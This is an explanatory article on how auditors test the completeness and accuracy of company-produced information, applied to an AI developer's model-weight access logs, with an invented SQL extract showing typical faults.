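# Testing whether a company's own access logs are complete and accurate: audit practice and AI model weights

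## What entity-produced information is, and why an access log counts as such

Entity-produced information is any report, list, log or extract that an audited organisation generates and an auditor uses as evidence. Auditors call this IPE, for "information produced by the entity". They rarely see a company's transactions happen, so they work largely from the company's own records. Before relying on a record, they test whether it is complete and accurate.

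The same difficulty arises when an AI developer tries to show outsiders that nobody has stolen its models. Suppose the developer states that over the past three months only forty of its staff opened the files holding its most capable model, and that no copy left its data centres. It sends an independent reviewer a file of 60,000 rows to check this, each describing one occasion on which an account opened, copied or moved the model's files. Forty staff names appear in the file, and no row describes a copy going anywhere it should not. The reviewer must decide whether to rely on the file, given that the developer's own systems recorded the events, its engineers wrote the query that extracted them, and it is offering the result as proof of its own good conduct.

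Definitions of IPE differ slightly in scope. Staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator of audit firms, use the phrase "information produced by the company" in *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024). They include invoices the company issues, shipping documents it creates, and data and reports from its computer systems. They exclude a customer's purchase order or a bank's record of a payment, because someone else produced it. *SOC Audit IPE Explained*, from the accounting firm Schneider Downs, has a wider definition that covers any report, data extract or documentation that an organisation provides to its auditors. The regulator's definition is more useful for the reviewer because it separates the developer's own log from records of external origin. If the developer rents storage from a cloud company, the cloud company's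 own record of who opened the files is external, even when the developer forwards it.

### Audits, attestation and SOC 2 reports

In a financial statement audit, an outside accountant examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they present its finances fairly in all material respects. The opinion provides reasonable assurance, which Graduate School USA's *Governmental Audit Types* distinguishes from absolute assurance. The PCAOB's *AS 1105* defines audit evidence as all the information the auditor uses to reach the conclusions behind that opinion. This includes information the company produces, which the auditor must test.

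An attestation engagement extends the method beyond financial statements. The auditor measures some subject matter, or another party's assertion about it, against suitable criteria. GAO's *Types of GAGAS Engagements* describes several forms, of which the examination matters most here: the auditor gathers enough evidence for reasonable assurance and gives an opinion. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal programmes for Congress, and GAGAS is its abbreviation for generally accepted government auditing standards.)

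A SOC 2 report results from an examination of this kind. An accounting firm, called the service auditor, reports on a service organisation's controls over security and related matters, either at one date (Type 1) or over a period (Type 2). The AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* explains that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) issues the professional standards for this work. A related report, SOC 1, covers controls relevant to financial reporting.

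All these engagements also rely on IT general controls, which govern who can access, change and operate a computer system, because the reliability of the system's reports depends on them.

### Completeness and accuracy

GAO's *Assessing Data Reliability* (2019), a guide for government auditors, defines data as reliable when they are applicable for the audit's purpose and sufficiently complete and accurate. Completeness is the extent to which the relevant records and fields are present and filled in. Accuracy is "the extent that recorded data reflect the actual underlying information". Applicability, which is easy to forget, means that the data are a valid measure of what the auditor wants to know.

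A record can be complete only in relation to a population. The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), in its version of the international standard on audit sampling, defines the population as the entire set of data from which the auditor selects a sample "and about which the auditor wishes to draw conclusions". Both parts of that definition cover the same events only if the record is complete. If events are missing from a log, the auditor samples the recorded entries but draws conclusions about all the events, including the missing ones.

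An auditor can test a list's accuracy by checking its entries against other evidence. For example, a manufacturer gives its auditor a list of the 212 machines and vehicles it bought during the year. Entry 87 is a milling machine, bought in March for $64,000. The auditor asks for the supplier's invoice and looks for the machine on the factory floor. The entry is inaccurate if the invoice shows $46,000, or if there is no machine because the purchase never happened.

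Now suppose the manufacturer bought a 213th machine and left it off the list. The auditor could check all 212 entries and find every one correct without learning about the missing machine. To find it, the auditor has to start with supplier invoices, bank payments or the machines on the floor, and check whether each machine is on the list. GAO likewise tells auditors to trace from the database back to source documents to find wrong or ineligible entries, and from source documents to the database to find missing ones.

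The PCAOB staff use a list like this one, of additions to fixed assets, to explain why completeness matters. They say an auditor who has not tested the list for completeness may fail to detect fictitious additions as well as errors. They probably have in mind a company that prints the auditor's list from its ledger. If somebody enters an invented machine in the ledger but keeps it off the printout, an auditor who picks items from the printout will not find it. So the auditor needs to know whether the list matches the ledger and whether the ledger matches what the company bought.

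Logs have the same two layers. A logging system records events, and someone then queries those records to produce the log extract that the auditor or reviewer receives. An event can be missing from the extract because the system never recorded it, because somebody deleted the record, or because the query left it out. The row is absent in all three cases, so the reviewer can't tell them apart from the extract alone.

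How much error an auditor can accept depends on how the data will be used. GAO says reliable data can contain errors, as long as they are too small to make a reasonable person doubt the finding that the data support. Leaving a $2,000 drill off a list of purchases worth several million dollars would not matter, but one row missing from the reviewer's file could be the record of the theft. GAO also judges reliability only for a particular purpose, so finding data reliable for one question does not establish that the whole database is reliable. The 60,000 rows might be good enough to show roughly how many staff work with the model each month and still be useless for showing that nobody stole it.

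### Model weights and the log of access to them

The files in the reviewer's case hold model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, uses the term for all the parameters a model acquires by training on massive datasets. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, given suitable computers. Developers spend heavily on data, algorithms and computing power to produce weights, and a thief gets them without that expense. A thief can also use the model almost without restraint, because the developer no longer controls how it runs. The study therefore treats theft as a possible national security matter as well as a commercial loss. It reports that at least one of the most capable models of the time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly.

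The log matters partly because a developer cannot call back a copy of the weights once someone has taken it. Copying also leaves the original files in place, so a good record of access may be the only sign that it happened. This record is particularly important for detecting insiders, whom the experts consulted by RAND generally regarded as a significant source of risk. An employee with permission to open the weights sets off no alarm by opening them, but the time of access, the destination or the amount of data copied might reveal a theft.

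A weight-access log records which person, program or AI agent read, copied or moved model weights, and when. For the lowest of its five security levels, RAND recommends logging which account accessed the weights and at what time. The reviewer could count the forty staff from those two fields. To check the developer's other claim, that no copy of the weights got out, the reviewer would need a more detailed log with five fields.

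| Field | What it records | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The account behind the access, and the person, program or AI agent using it | To compare actual use with the list of those who have permission |
| Time | When the access began and ended | To place the event in the review period and match it with other records |
| Object | Which model, which file and which stored copy | To tell the most capable model from an old experiment |
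| Action | Reading, copying, moving or deleting, with the destination of any copy | To separate ordinary use from removal |
| Volume | How much data passed | To tell a complete copy from a glance at one small file |

Any field in the log can be wrong, and the identity field can mislead even when it is right. If an intruder logs in with a stolen password, the log correctly names the account, but the reviewer wrongly concludes that its owner opened the files. GAO's test of applicability is needed alongside the other two because an account's activity is only an indirect measure of what a person did.

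For its second security level, RAND recommends recording every sensitive interaction in a system that accepts new entries but allows no edits. It counts an interaction as sensitive if it involves direct access to the weights, code that can access them, or code or configuration that affects the system's security. RAND also warns that an organisation may have several untracked copies of the weights, for instance because researchers copied them to another server to work on. A log attached to the main store could therefore record every access to that store and still miss part of the population, which is all access to the weights, wherever they are.

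### Why the log counts

Audit firms class logs as IPE. Forvis Mazars' *IPE Readiness in SOC Examinations* (2026) lists them alongside reports, spreadsheets and dashboards. The firm's slides, *IPE Fundamentals for SOC Examinations* (2026), give examples from SOC 2 work that are similar to the reviewer's file: reports on logical access, incident logs, and logs showing that a company monitors system activity. Schneider Downs adds transaction logs and user access listings. A reviewer would want both a user access listing, which shows who may open a system, and an access log, which shows who did. None of these firms is writing about model weights, but a weight-access log also counts as IPE because the developer generates it and the reviewer uses it as evidence, which is all the definition requires.

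People at the developer shape an access log even though a machine writes it. They decided which events the system would record, and some of them may be able to switch the recording off. They also wrote the report logic (the code or query that selects and transforms the stored records) and chose its parameters, such as the dates and types of account to include. A log does seem to leave less room for error or invention than a list that a finance department compiles by hand, and Forvis Mazars warns that manual filtering or editing often lowers the reliance an auditor will place on a report compared with system-generated data. But the firm also holds that a report does not become audit evidence merely because a system generated it.

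The last of those choices can unintentionally do a lot of damage. Both people and programs open model weights, since a server has to load them before it can run the model, and in a busy company programs may account for far more accesses than staff do. An engineer preparing a readable file might well filter out the programs' accesses. Forvis Mazars advises instead that a complete population include privileged accounts, system accounts and service accounts, which are the accounts programs use. In the reviewer's case, the filtered file would leave out any accesses by an intruder who had taken over a service account.

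An access log is still entity-produced if the reviewer runs the query in person at the developer's console. This removes the risk that somebody altered the file in transit, but the underlying records remain the developer's. GAO tells auditors to assess computer-processed information whether they receive it from the organisation or extract it themselves. They must do so even if their report names the source of the data.

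Companies also use such records to run their controls, so an untested log undermines reliance on those controls as well as the reviewer's own conclusions. For example, the developer's security manager may check the weight-access log every month for anything unusual, and the developer may offer that review as further reassurance. If the log omits some accesses, the manager did not review them. Forvis Mazars writes of SOC examinations in general that an auditor with an incomplete population cannot conclude that the control addressed the full risk, however carefully someone carried it out.

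GAO allows auditors to find data reliable, unreliable or of "undetermined reliability". The third finding is for cases in which they cannot resolve doubts about the data or have too little information to judge it. One cause is limited access to the source, which GAO expects especially with data from private organisations and where there are security concerns. Both conditions apply to an AI developer guarding its weights. Auditors should still look for corroborating evidence and press the data's owners for more information. If they get nothing more and still use the data, they have to make its limitations clear to the reader.

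## What auditing standards require before the information is used

The auditor of a US public company must do specific work on a report the company produces before relying on it. The main rules are in AS 1105, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence. A service auditor preparing a SOC 2 report follows the AICPA's attestation standards instead, and auditors in many other countries follow International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 500. An outside reviewer of an AI developer may not be bound by any of these standards. AS 1105 is the best place to start because it is the most exact about what an auditor must do with information from the company itself.

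### Quantity and quality of evidence

The PCAOB requires auditors to obtain "sufficient appropriate audit evidence" to give them a reasonable basis for their opinion. Sufficiency refers to the quantity of evidence. Auditors need more evidence as the risk of a serious error rises, and less additional evidence as its quality improves. To be appropriate, evidence must be of good quality, which means it is both relevant and reliable.

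An auditor cannot make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same type. If the developer's query omits every access by one type of account, a reviewer who asks for twelve months of the log instead of three gets about four times as many rows, with the same accounts missing.

Relevance depends partly on whether the auditor designs a test to find overstatement (entries that should not be there) or understatement (entries that are missing). The reviewer in our case is mainly worried about missing entries, so checking the recorded accesses would be little help, just as checking the manufacturer's 212 listed machines could not reveal the one missing from the list.

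For reliability, AS 1105 has four general comparisons. The right-hand column applies them to a weight-access log.

| Generally more reliable | Generally less reliable | With a weight-access log |
|---|---|---|
| A knowledgeable source independent of the company | Internal company sources alone | A cloud provider's record of who read the files, against the developer's own record |
| Company information under effective controls | Company information under weak controls | A log that engineers cannot edit, against one that they can |
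| Evidence the auditor obtains directly | Evidence the auditor obtains indirectly | Records the reviewer takes from the logging system, against a file sent by email |
| Original documents | Copies and converted files | The stored records, against a spreadsheet made from them |

These comparisons can conflict. A reviewer who personally runs the query obtains the log directly, but the source is still internal. Independent sources can also have weaknesses, so the auditor has to evaluate any restriction or disclaimer that a third party attaches to its evidence. If a cloud provider warns that its records may be missing some events, the reviewer has to consider both the warning and the provider's independence.

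### Testing the information or the controls over it

Under paragraph .10 of AS 1105, the auditor can test either the accuracy and completeness of information the company produces or the controls over them. In either case, the auditor should also evaluate whether the information is "sufficiently precise and detailed" for the audit. In PCAOB standards, "should" means that auditors must comply unless they can show that something else they did achieved the same objective.

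A reviewer can test one file directly, for example by comparing the developer's 60,000 rows with an independent record of the same events. The reviewer can also test the controls over the process that produces such files, for example by checking who can change the query, who approves a change and whether an engineer can delete stored records. If those controls worked throughout the three months, they support every extract the developer made in that time, including ones the reviewer never opened.

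The controls include IT general controls and automated application controls "where applicable". An automated application control is a check built into a program, such as a rule that rejects any log entry without an account name. PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) added this wording to paragraph .10. Some commenters feared that the changes would require auditors to test computer controls every time and find them effective. The Board replied that it had not intended this. Some company information is not electronic, and people check some of it by hand.

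But the Board also said that auditors should test the computer controls in some cases, such as when a company initiates, records, processes or reports a significant amount of the relevant information electronically. Access logs exist only electronically, so by analogy a reviewer of weight access would find it hard to rely on direct testing alone, even though paragraph .10 presents the two kinds of test as alternatives.

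The requirement that information be precise and detailed enough is easy to overlook, because a record can be complete and accurate without meeting it. Suppose the developer rounds the volume of each transfer to the nearest terabyte, and a copy of the weights takes up 400 gigabytes. The log would record the theft with the right account and time but, correctly rounded, a volume of zero. A table of daily totals would not be detailed enough, because it would not show where any single copy went.

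Under the 2024 amendments, the relevance of information also depends on its level of detail. In the Board's example, a company values home loans based on the prices of the houses that secure them. Sales data for houses, broken down by area, would be more relevant evidence than data that mix houses with commercial buildings. The Board did not prescribe a level of detail because the right one depends on what the auditor is trying to find out.

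#### Asking staff is not enough

Auditors ask the engineer who runs a log whether it is complete, but they cannot rely on the answer alone. Under a note to paragraph .17 of the PCAOB's rule, inquiry of company personnel "by itself" cannot support a conclusion that a control is effective or provide enough evidence about an assertion in the accounts.

The rule applies to honest mistakes as well as lies. An engineer may believe that her query covers every storage area because it did when she wrote it, a year before a colleague set up another one. The reviewer can still use her answer to find the query and the list of storage areas to compare it with, but the evidence comes from reading the query and making the comparison.

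### Information the company received from someone else

Companies also give auditors information from outsiders, such as customers' purchase orders, carriers' shipping records or banks' lists of payments. PCAOB standards previously had no specific rule for such information when the company provided it electronically. The PCAOB saw a risk that the company could change the information before the auditor sees it, so it added paragraph .10A, which applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025.

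The auditor first finds out where the information came from and how the company received, maintained and processed it, including the nature of any modifications. The auditor can then either test whether the company modified the information and evaluate the effect of any modification, or test the controls over receiving, maintaining and processing it. This choice is similar to the one in paragraph .10.

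To test for modification, the auditor can compare the file with what the company originally received, or with a copy obtained directly from the outside source. The Board gives the example of a company that converts dates from the European format to the American one, which need not affect reliability. Deleting records or improperly altering a customer's details or the amount of a transaction can affect it, even if no one meant to mislead. In an access log, correctly converting every time to a single time zone would be harmless, but removing the rows for one account would not.

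Commenters on the proposal pointed out that some smaller companies may have no controls that an auditor could test. The Board reworded the paragraph to make clear that testing the information is enough. It also left the amount of work to the auditor's judgement, though it expected auditors to scrutinize evidence used to test an account or a control more than information used only to identify risks.

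Audit firms still wanted to know when they could skip the testing, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which approved the amendments, encouraged the PCAOB to issue guidance. The PCAOB published its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) that September. If an auditor concludes that there is "no more than a remote possibility" that someone has changed the information in a way that makes it unreliable, the PCAOB will not treat the lack of separate testing as a breach of its standards. The auditor must base this conclusion on the risk of error in the accounts, the importance of the information and the results of other audit work.

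The concession affects only how the PCAOB will inspect and enforce paragraph .10A and does not change its text. The auditor still has to understand the source and the company's process, and the usual duties of care and documentation continue to apply.

PCAOB's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (October 2025) gives three worked cases. These are the staff's views and do not have the force of rules.

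- **Suppliers' invoices.** A company receives invoices as PDF files and stores them unchanged. They come from many unrelated suppliers, each is a tiny part of total expenses, and the auditor has assessed the risk as lower. The auditor can do without separate testing.
- **A bank feed.** A company receives daily records of customers' payments from its bank and converts them into a format that its accounting system can store. The auditor wants to compare all settled sales with these records, and the risk is moderate. Testing is necessary. The auditor can check a selection of payments against bank statements that the audit has already found reliable, or test the controls over how the company receives, processes and keeps the feed.
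- **Tax rates.** A company's tax manager downloads official tax rates and types them into a system, which later exports them to a file. The auditor compares the file with the rates on the tax authorities' websites while recalculating the tax. That comparison already does what paragraph .10A requires, so no further testing is needed.

### Which paragraph fits a cloud provider's log?

Suppose the developer keeps its weights in storage rented from a cloud provider. The provider's systems record each time an account reads a file and send the records to the developer, which keeps them in its own archive. When the reviewer asks for three months of records, one of the developer's engineers exports them.

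Paragraph .10A fits this log better than paragraph .10, as long as the developer has only stored, converted and exported it. The provider is the outside source, and the developer received the records electronically and passed them on. The PCAOB staff applied paragraph .10A to the bank feed, a close parallel, even though the company had converted it and stored it in its own system. The reviewer would therefore compare the exported file with a copy taken straight from the provider, or test the controls over the archive and the export. If the two copies disagree, the reviewer cannot just pick one, because AS 1105 requires auditors to do the work needed to resolve an inconsistency between sources.

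A reviewer should not use the September 2025 concession here. The invoices in the staff's example were individually unimportant, whereas this log may be the main evidence for the developer's claim. The developer also has the means to remove rows and could have a reason to, so the possibility of a damaging change would be hard to call remote.

Paragraph .10 applies once the engineer uses the records to produce new information. Suppose she matches the provider's account numbers with the staff directory to make a table showing how often each employee opened the model. The directory, the matching and the counting are the developer's work, even if nobody has altered the provider's records. The reviewer would need to test the table's accuracy and completeness, or the controls over them, as well as the reliability of the underlying records. One commenter told the PCAOB that external information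 can change so much inside a company's systems that it stops being external. The final wording of paragraph .10A does not specify when this happens.

The provider may also be a service organisation, a business whose services form part of its customer's information systems. A footnote to AS 1105 refers auditors who use information produced by a service organisation to other standards, chiefly AS 2601. A commenter asked how that footnote relates to paragraph .10A. The Board chose not to address service organisations in the 2024 amendments and referred to a separate project on them. The classification of a cloud log is therefore partly unsettled, even for auditors bound by the rules.

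Paragraph .10A guards against changes to external information but does little to address events that the source never recorded. If the provider's log covers only the main store and researchers keep untracked copies elsewhere, the exported file can match the provider's original row for row and still omit every access to those copies. A cloud log whose coverage the customer can set therefore needs the completeness test in paragraph .10, however the log is formally classified.

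### When a company's own control uses the log

An auditor may use a log as direct evidence, for instance to count the people who opened the weights. The auditor may also want to rely on a control that the company runs using a log. For example, the developer's security manager checks the weight-access log every month for anything unusual.

Under AS 2201, the PCAOB's standard for auditing a public company's internal controls over financial reporting, auditors often test controls in which a manager reads a report and follows up on anything unusual. PCAOB staff explained in Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11 (2013) that when such a control uses a report from a computer system, the control's effectiveness depends partly on the controls over the report's accuracy and completeness. The auditor therefore has to test both the manager's review and the controls over the report.

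To test the review, the auditor would find out what the manager was looking for, how unusual an access had to be before the manager questioned it, and what happened after the manager asked. The control could fail even if all of this were in order. For example, suppose an engineer sets up the monthly report in January with a fixed list of accounts. In February the developer gives a new account to a contractor, who uses it to open the weights thirty times in March. The manager reads every line of the March report, questions four of them, keeps notes of the answers and signs it, but the report omits the contractor's account because it wasn't on the January list.

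Testing the reviewer's file would not reveal this problem. The developer may have produced the 60,000 rows with a fresh query that included the contractor, so the file could be complete even though the manager's report was not. The reviewer would then have good information about who opened the weights but would wrongly believe that someone at the developer had been monitoring access. Conversely, the manager's report could be sound while the engineer makes a mistake in the special extract for the reviewer.

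The manager's report also came out three times in the period, and someone could have changed its parameters between months. Checking the March copy against other records would test only the March report. Controls over who can change the report, if they worked throughout the period, would support the reports for all three months. The staff's emphasis on those controls therefore makes sense for a review that a company repeats.

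### Attestation standards and ISA 500

In the AICPA's attestation standards, AT-C 105 covers all attestation engagements, and AT-C 205 covers the kind of examination that leads to a SOC 2 report. Under AT-C 105, accountants should accept an engagement only if they expect to be able to obtain the evidence they need. This includes access to all the relevant information the company knows of and unrestricted access to the people who can provide evidence. A reviewer who receives one file from a developer and cannot question the developer's engineers would not meet that condition.

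AT-C 205 requires the service auditor to evaluate whether information from the company is sufficiently reliable for the purpose. This includes, "as necessary", obtaining evidence about its accuracy and completeness and deciding whether it is precise and detailed enough. ISA 500 has an almost identical requirement. The Australian version, published by the Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB), requires the auditor to obtain evidence about accuracy and completeness "as necessary in the circumstances".

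These phrases make both standards looser than AS 1105, under which the auditor tests either the information or the controls over it. A service auditor could decide that a minor report needs neither test. The difference shrinks as the information becomes more important. If a service auditor selects a sample of accesses from a log, the log defines the population, and the auditor would find it hard to justify going without evidence that the log is complete.

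The standards also differ slightly on inquiry. Under the guidance in ISA 500, inquiry alone "ordinarily" does not provide sufficient evidence that a control worked, while the PCAOB's note has no such qualification.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) is revising ISA 500. It approved an earlier draft for consultation in September 2022 (IAASB, 2022) and released a new one in August 2026, with comments due by December 15, 2026 (IAASB, *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response*, 2026). Its work plan targets late 2027 for the final text (IAASB, 2026). Auditors would have at least another 18 months before they had to apply it, so the current wording is likely to govern audits until about the middle of 2029.

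The draft would bring the international rules closer to AS 1105. AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) explains that auditors would have to evaluate the relevance and reliability of all information they intend to use, rather than only consider them as they must now. A new paragraph would require auditors to obtain evidence about reliability by testing the relevant controls or by other audit procedures. The draft also states that information becomes audit evidence only after the auditor has applied procedures to it, so the developer's 60,000 rows would not yet be evidence when the auditor receives them.

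The draft lists five attributes of reliability: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. Auditors would decide which of them matter for a given purpose, and the IAASB does not intend the list as a checklist. The requirement on the accuracy and completeness of company information would still apply only to the extent necessary. In a June board paper on the draft, the AUASB (2026) noted that auditors would not have to document how they considered each attribute. This is a weakness for an outsider who later wants to know why an auditor trusted a log.

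The cloud log would be easier to classify under the draft. Under its guidance, information counts as the company's own if the company generated it, or if the company obtained it from outside and then processed it or incorporated it into its information system. A provider's log that the developer has loaded into its own archive would probably count as the developer's own, and the auditor would have to consider whether it was complete and whether anyone had changed it.

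## Testing a log extract for completeness and accuracy

To test a log extract directly, an auditor first finds out how the company made it. Linford & Co's *IUC & IPE Audit Procedures*, a guide from a US audit firm, divides a system-generated report into source data (the stored records), report logic (the query) and parameters (the query's settings). The exported file is a fourth part, because people can change it after it leaves the system.

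A fault in one part can make the extract incomplete or inaccurate even if the other parts are correct. BDO's *IT Audit Considerations for Information Produced by the Entity (IPE)* warns, for example, that wrong query criteria can exclude relevant data "even when underlying data is sound".

In this invented example, a developer gives a reviewer a spreadsheet of 12,480 read events and says it lists every read of one weight store from 1 January to 31 March. (Whether other stores belong in scope is a separate question.) Each row has an event number, a time, an account, a file name and a byte count. The two sides have agreed to count days in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which the logging system uses.

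The file has four faults. It stops a day early, its times are seven or eight hours out, it omits every read by a service account, and somebody has deleted twelve rows. An engineer at the developer produced it with this query, written in the database language SQL:

```
SELECT event_id,
       event_time AT TIME ZONE 'America/Los_Angeles' AS time_utc,
       account, file_name, bytes
FROM   weight_store_reads
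WHERE  event_time BETWEEN :start_date AND :end_date
  AND  account_type = 'staff'
```

The engineer typed 1 January and 31 March into a form, and the database used those dates in place of `:start_date` and `:end_date`.

### Source data

Source data are incomplete if the system never recorded an event or if the record later disappeared. Some systems record certain events only after someone turns on an optional setting. Moschella's *SOC 2 Challenges*, an article from the accounting firm Keiter, gives the example of firewalls, which generally need optional logging turned on before a company can list changes to their settings.

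A query may also miss records because they are stored elsewhere. Singleton (2014), in *What Every IT Auditor Should Know About Computer-generated Reports*, tells auditors to check that a report uses the right data file. Suppose a logging system moves records to an archive after sixty days. A query of the main table on 1 April would return almost nothing from January, even though the query would look correct.

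The auditor therefore asks which system and table the records came from, what feeds that table, and where else the company stores records of the same kind. In the invented case, the storage servers write their read records to a single table, `weight_store_reads`, and the developer has no archive. The reviewer can conclude that the engineer queried the right table, but still has to test whether it contains every read, either against outside evidence or through the controls over the logging system.

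Auditors prefer a list generated by a system to one that somebody typed. Linford & Co describes an auditor who asks for a list of every change to an application and receives a word-processor document with three entries. The company may have made only three changes, but the document has no supporting detail and its author could easily have forgotten a fourth. The auditor may ask for a list taken directly from the library that stores the application's code. Moschella accepts that some lists can only be manual, such as who holds the keys to a building. An auditor can probably rely on a manual list if the company shows that only appropriate staff can edit it.

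### Report logic

To check the report logic, the auditor asks for a copy of the query. GAO recommends requesting the code behind any data extract and comparing it with the original request. Schneider Downs' *Information Produced by the Entity (IPE) 101* directs auditors to three parts of a query. The SELECT section should match the file's column headings, the FROM section identifies the tables, and the WHERE section contains the filters.

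The last line of the developer's query keeps only staff accounts. This removes 29,307 reads by service accounts, more than twice the number of reads in the file.

The time-zone fault is in the SELECT section, which converts each time to California time but names the column `time_utc`. A read at 11:00 UTC on 11 February, which is 3 a.m. in California, appears in the file as 03:00. A reviewer who trusts the heading and converts 03:00 UTC to California time gets 7 p.m. on 10 February, so a read in the middle of the night looks like an engineer working a little late.

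The missing day comes from the BETWEEN condition. The database treats a date without a time as midnight at the start of that day, so a query ending on "31 March" leaves out everything logged after that midnight. Someone who knows SQL well would probably spot this, but an auditor checking that the right dates were in the right places might not.

Schneider Downs warns that queries can become complex very quickly and that auditors therefore rely on reading them less often. The developer's query is only a few lines long, but a real one might combine several tables and call other saved queries. A reviewer who can't follow it could ask a database specialist to write a new query from the original request and compare the results. Forvis Mazars holds that auditors cannot rely on a report if the company cannot explain how it generates it.

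A copy of the query shows what the code would select but does not prove that the engineer used it to make the file. This matters most for a one-off query. PwC's *Thinking outside the SOX* describes such queries as riskier than reports that go through a company's normal process for testing and approving changes, because the user can choose any parameters. BDO's *Understanding and Managing Information Produced by the Entity in Audits* says companies should consider who can access the data and the query during extraction.

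A developer that expects to supply the same extract every quarter could save the query as a fixed report. Schneider Downs suggests that once auditors have verified a report, they can typically rely on that work for three to five years, depending on the risk, as long as nobody changes the report. Auditors check who last changed it and when. But if the developer starts recording some weight reads in a second table, the unchanged query will miss them. The reviewer therefore needs to ask about changes to the storage and logging systems as well as to the query.

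### Parameters

A correct query can still be run with the wrong parameters. Moschella describes a company that gives its auditor a report ending on 31 October for an audit period that runs to 31 December, so the report is missing every event from the last two months.

The usual evidence is a screenshot of the parameters someone entered. Schneider Downs advises companies to include the date and time, the name or address of the system, and the whole menu rather than just the relevant line. The whole menu might show a ticked box that limits the report to active accounts, which would exclude anyone who left during the quarter.

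In the invented case, the image shows 1 January and 31 March, the dates the reviewer requested. It shows what the engineer typed but not how the database interpreted those dates, so the reviewer cannot tell from it that a day is missing.

The reviewer can find the missing day by checking the dates in the file. GAO's data tests include looking for dates outside the valid period, gaps in continuous data, and unexpected dips that could indicate missing records. When the reviewer sorts the rows by time, the first is from 16:04 on 31 December and the last from 16:57 on 30 March. The first row is about eight hours too early, which is the difference between UTC and California time in winter. The last row is about 31 hours before the end of the quarter. California had put its clocks forward by then, so the conversion accounts for seven of those hours, and the missing day accounts for the other 24.

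A gap does not always mean that records are missing, because it is possible that nobody used the store that day. But staff read this store about 140 times a day, so a day with no reads would be hard to believe.

### The exported file

Companies often export reports to spreadsheets, where people can filter, edit or overwrite the data without leaving a trace. BDO lists this among the problems auditors commonly meet. Data can also go missing without anyone editing them, and Schneider Downs mentions losses during the transfer from the application to the reporting tool. A log can also be too long for the spreadsheet, since a Microsoft Excel sheet holds at most 1,048,576 rows.

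KPMG's *IPE audits and inspections* (2023) still classes a report as a report after someone extracts it into Excel, provided they don't change it. If they add or delete data, it becomes a spreadsheet, which the auditor has to treat as something a person made. KPMG also recommends keeping a chain of custody, a record of who has held the file since extraction.

The developer's query returned 12,492 rows, and the database displayed that count. The engineer then opened the export in a spreadsheet program and deleted twelve rows, leaving 12,480. A reviewer with a screenshot of the database's count can compare it with the number of rows in the file and see that twelve are missing.

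A matching count would not prove that the file was intact, because someone could have replaced twelve rows with copies of others or changed the account name in a row. A search for duplicate event numbers would find simple copies but not the changed name.

A hash can detect all of these changes. It is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing one character in the file changes the hash, and for a modern method such as SHA-256 there is no publicly known practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The reviewer records the hash when the export finishes and calculates it again for the file that arrives. If the two match, the file has not changed since it was exported from the database.

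If the engineer deletes rows and then calculates the hash, it will match the edited file. The reviewer should watch the hash being calculated before anyone opens the export, or at least obtain the hash by a route the engineer does not control.

The hashes can differ even if no one hid anything. For example, opening a file in a spreadsheet program and saving it can change how the dates are written, which changes the hash. Schneider Downs advises companies to keep the original export. The reviewer can compare it with the delivered file to find and read the twelve missing rows. They may be duplicates that the engineer removed, or they may record twelve reads by one person on one night.

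### Comparing record counts

Auditors often compare the number of records in a file with a total from the system, but what this test can detect depends on which total they use. The count that appears when the query finishes includes only records that passed the query's filters, so it can reveal only losses that happened afterwards. To detect reads that the query left out, the reviewer needs a count of all reads in the table for all account types and the whole period, including 31 March.

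| Invented example | Read events |
|---|---:|
| Reads in the table, 1 January to 31 March | 41,940 |
| Service-account reads that the filter removed | −29,307 |
| Staff reads on 31 March that the end date cut off | −141 |
| **Rows that the query returned** | **12,492** |
| Rows that someone deleted in the spreadsheet | −12 |
| **Rows in the delivered file** | **12,480** |

The time-zone fault is not in the table because it changes the times but not the number of rows, so comparing totals could not detect it.

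Two mistakes can also cancel out in a total, as they would if the file omitted 141 reads from March and wrongly included 141 from December. Counts for each day and each type of account would be a stronger test, and a database would take only a little longer to produce them. Daily counts would also reveal the time-zone fault, because it moves reads from the early hours of each UTC day to the day before.

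### Watching the extraction

Moschella suggests that an auditor may need to watch someone generate the report when an image of the parameters or a copy of the query is not enough. A reviewer of weight access has good reason to start by watching the extraction, because a query, an image and a file emailed separately might come from three different runs. An observer can see that they belong together.

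The reviewer first checks the name of the server, because the engineer could be connected to a test copy of the database. The engineer displays the query, enters the dates and runs it. The reviewer notes the row count, watches the export, records the hash and takes a copy of the file before the session ends. In the invented case, these steps would have prevented or exposed the deletion of the twelve rows. The other three faults would have remained, because the engineer would have run the same faulty query in front of the reviewer.

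Under PCAOB rules, observation provides evidence only about the moment it takes place, and people may act differently when watched. The first limit matters less for a single extraction than for a monthly routine, because the reviewer wants to know about that particular extraction. But watching the extraction doesn't show how records entered the table during the previous three months, or whether anyone removed some the day before.

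Running the query again also helps. Schneider Downs advises companies to make sure someone else could re-run a report and get the same output. If the developer runs the same query a week later for the same closed quarter, the results should be identical. A difference would suggest that records arrived late or that somebody changed or deleted them.

### The two directions of testing

As with the manufacturer's list of machines, the reviewer tests accuracy by checking rows of the file against the source records. To test completeness, the reviewer takes events from a source outside the file and looks for them in the file. BDO calls these "report-to-source" and "source-to-report" testing.

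The accuracy test exposes the time-zone fault. The reviewer picks twenty rows from across the quarter, uses the event numbers to find the stored records, and compares every field. The accounts, file names and byte counts agree, but every time is wrong, by eight hours in rows from January and February and by seven hours in rows from late March. This pattern suggests a conversion error. If all twenty rows had come from late March, the developer might have added seven hours throughout the file and left the times wrong for most of the quarter.

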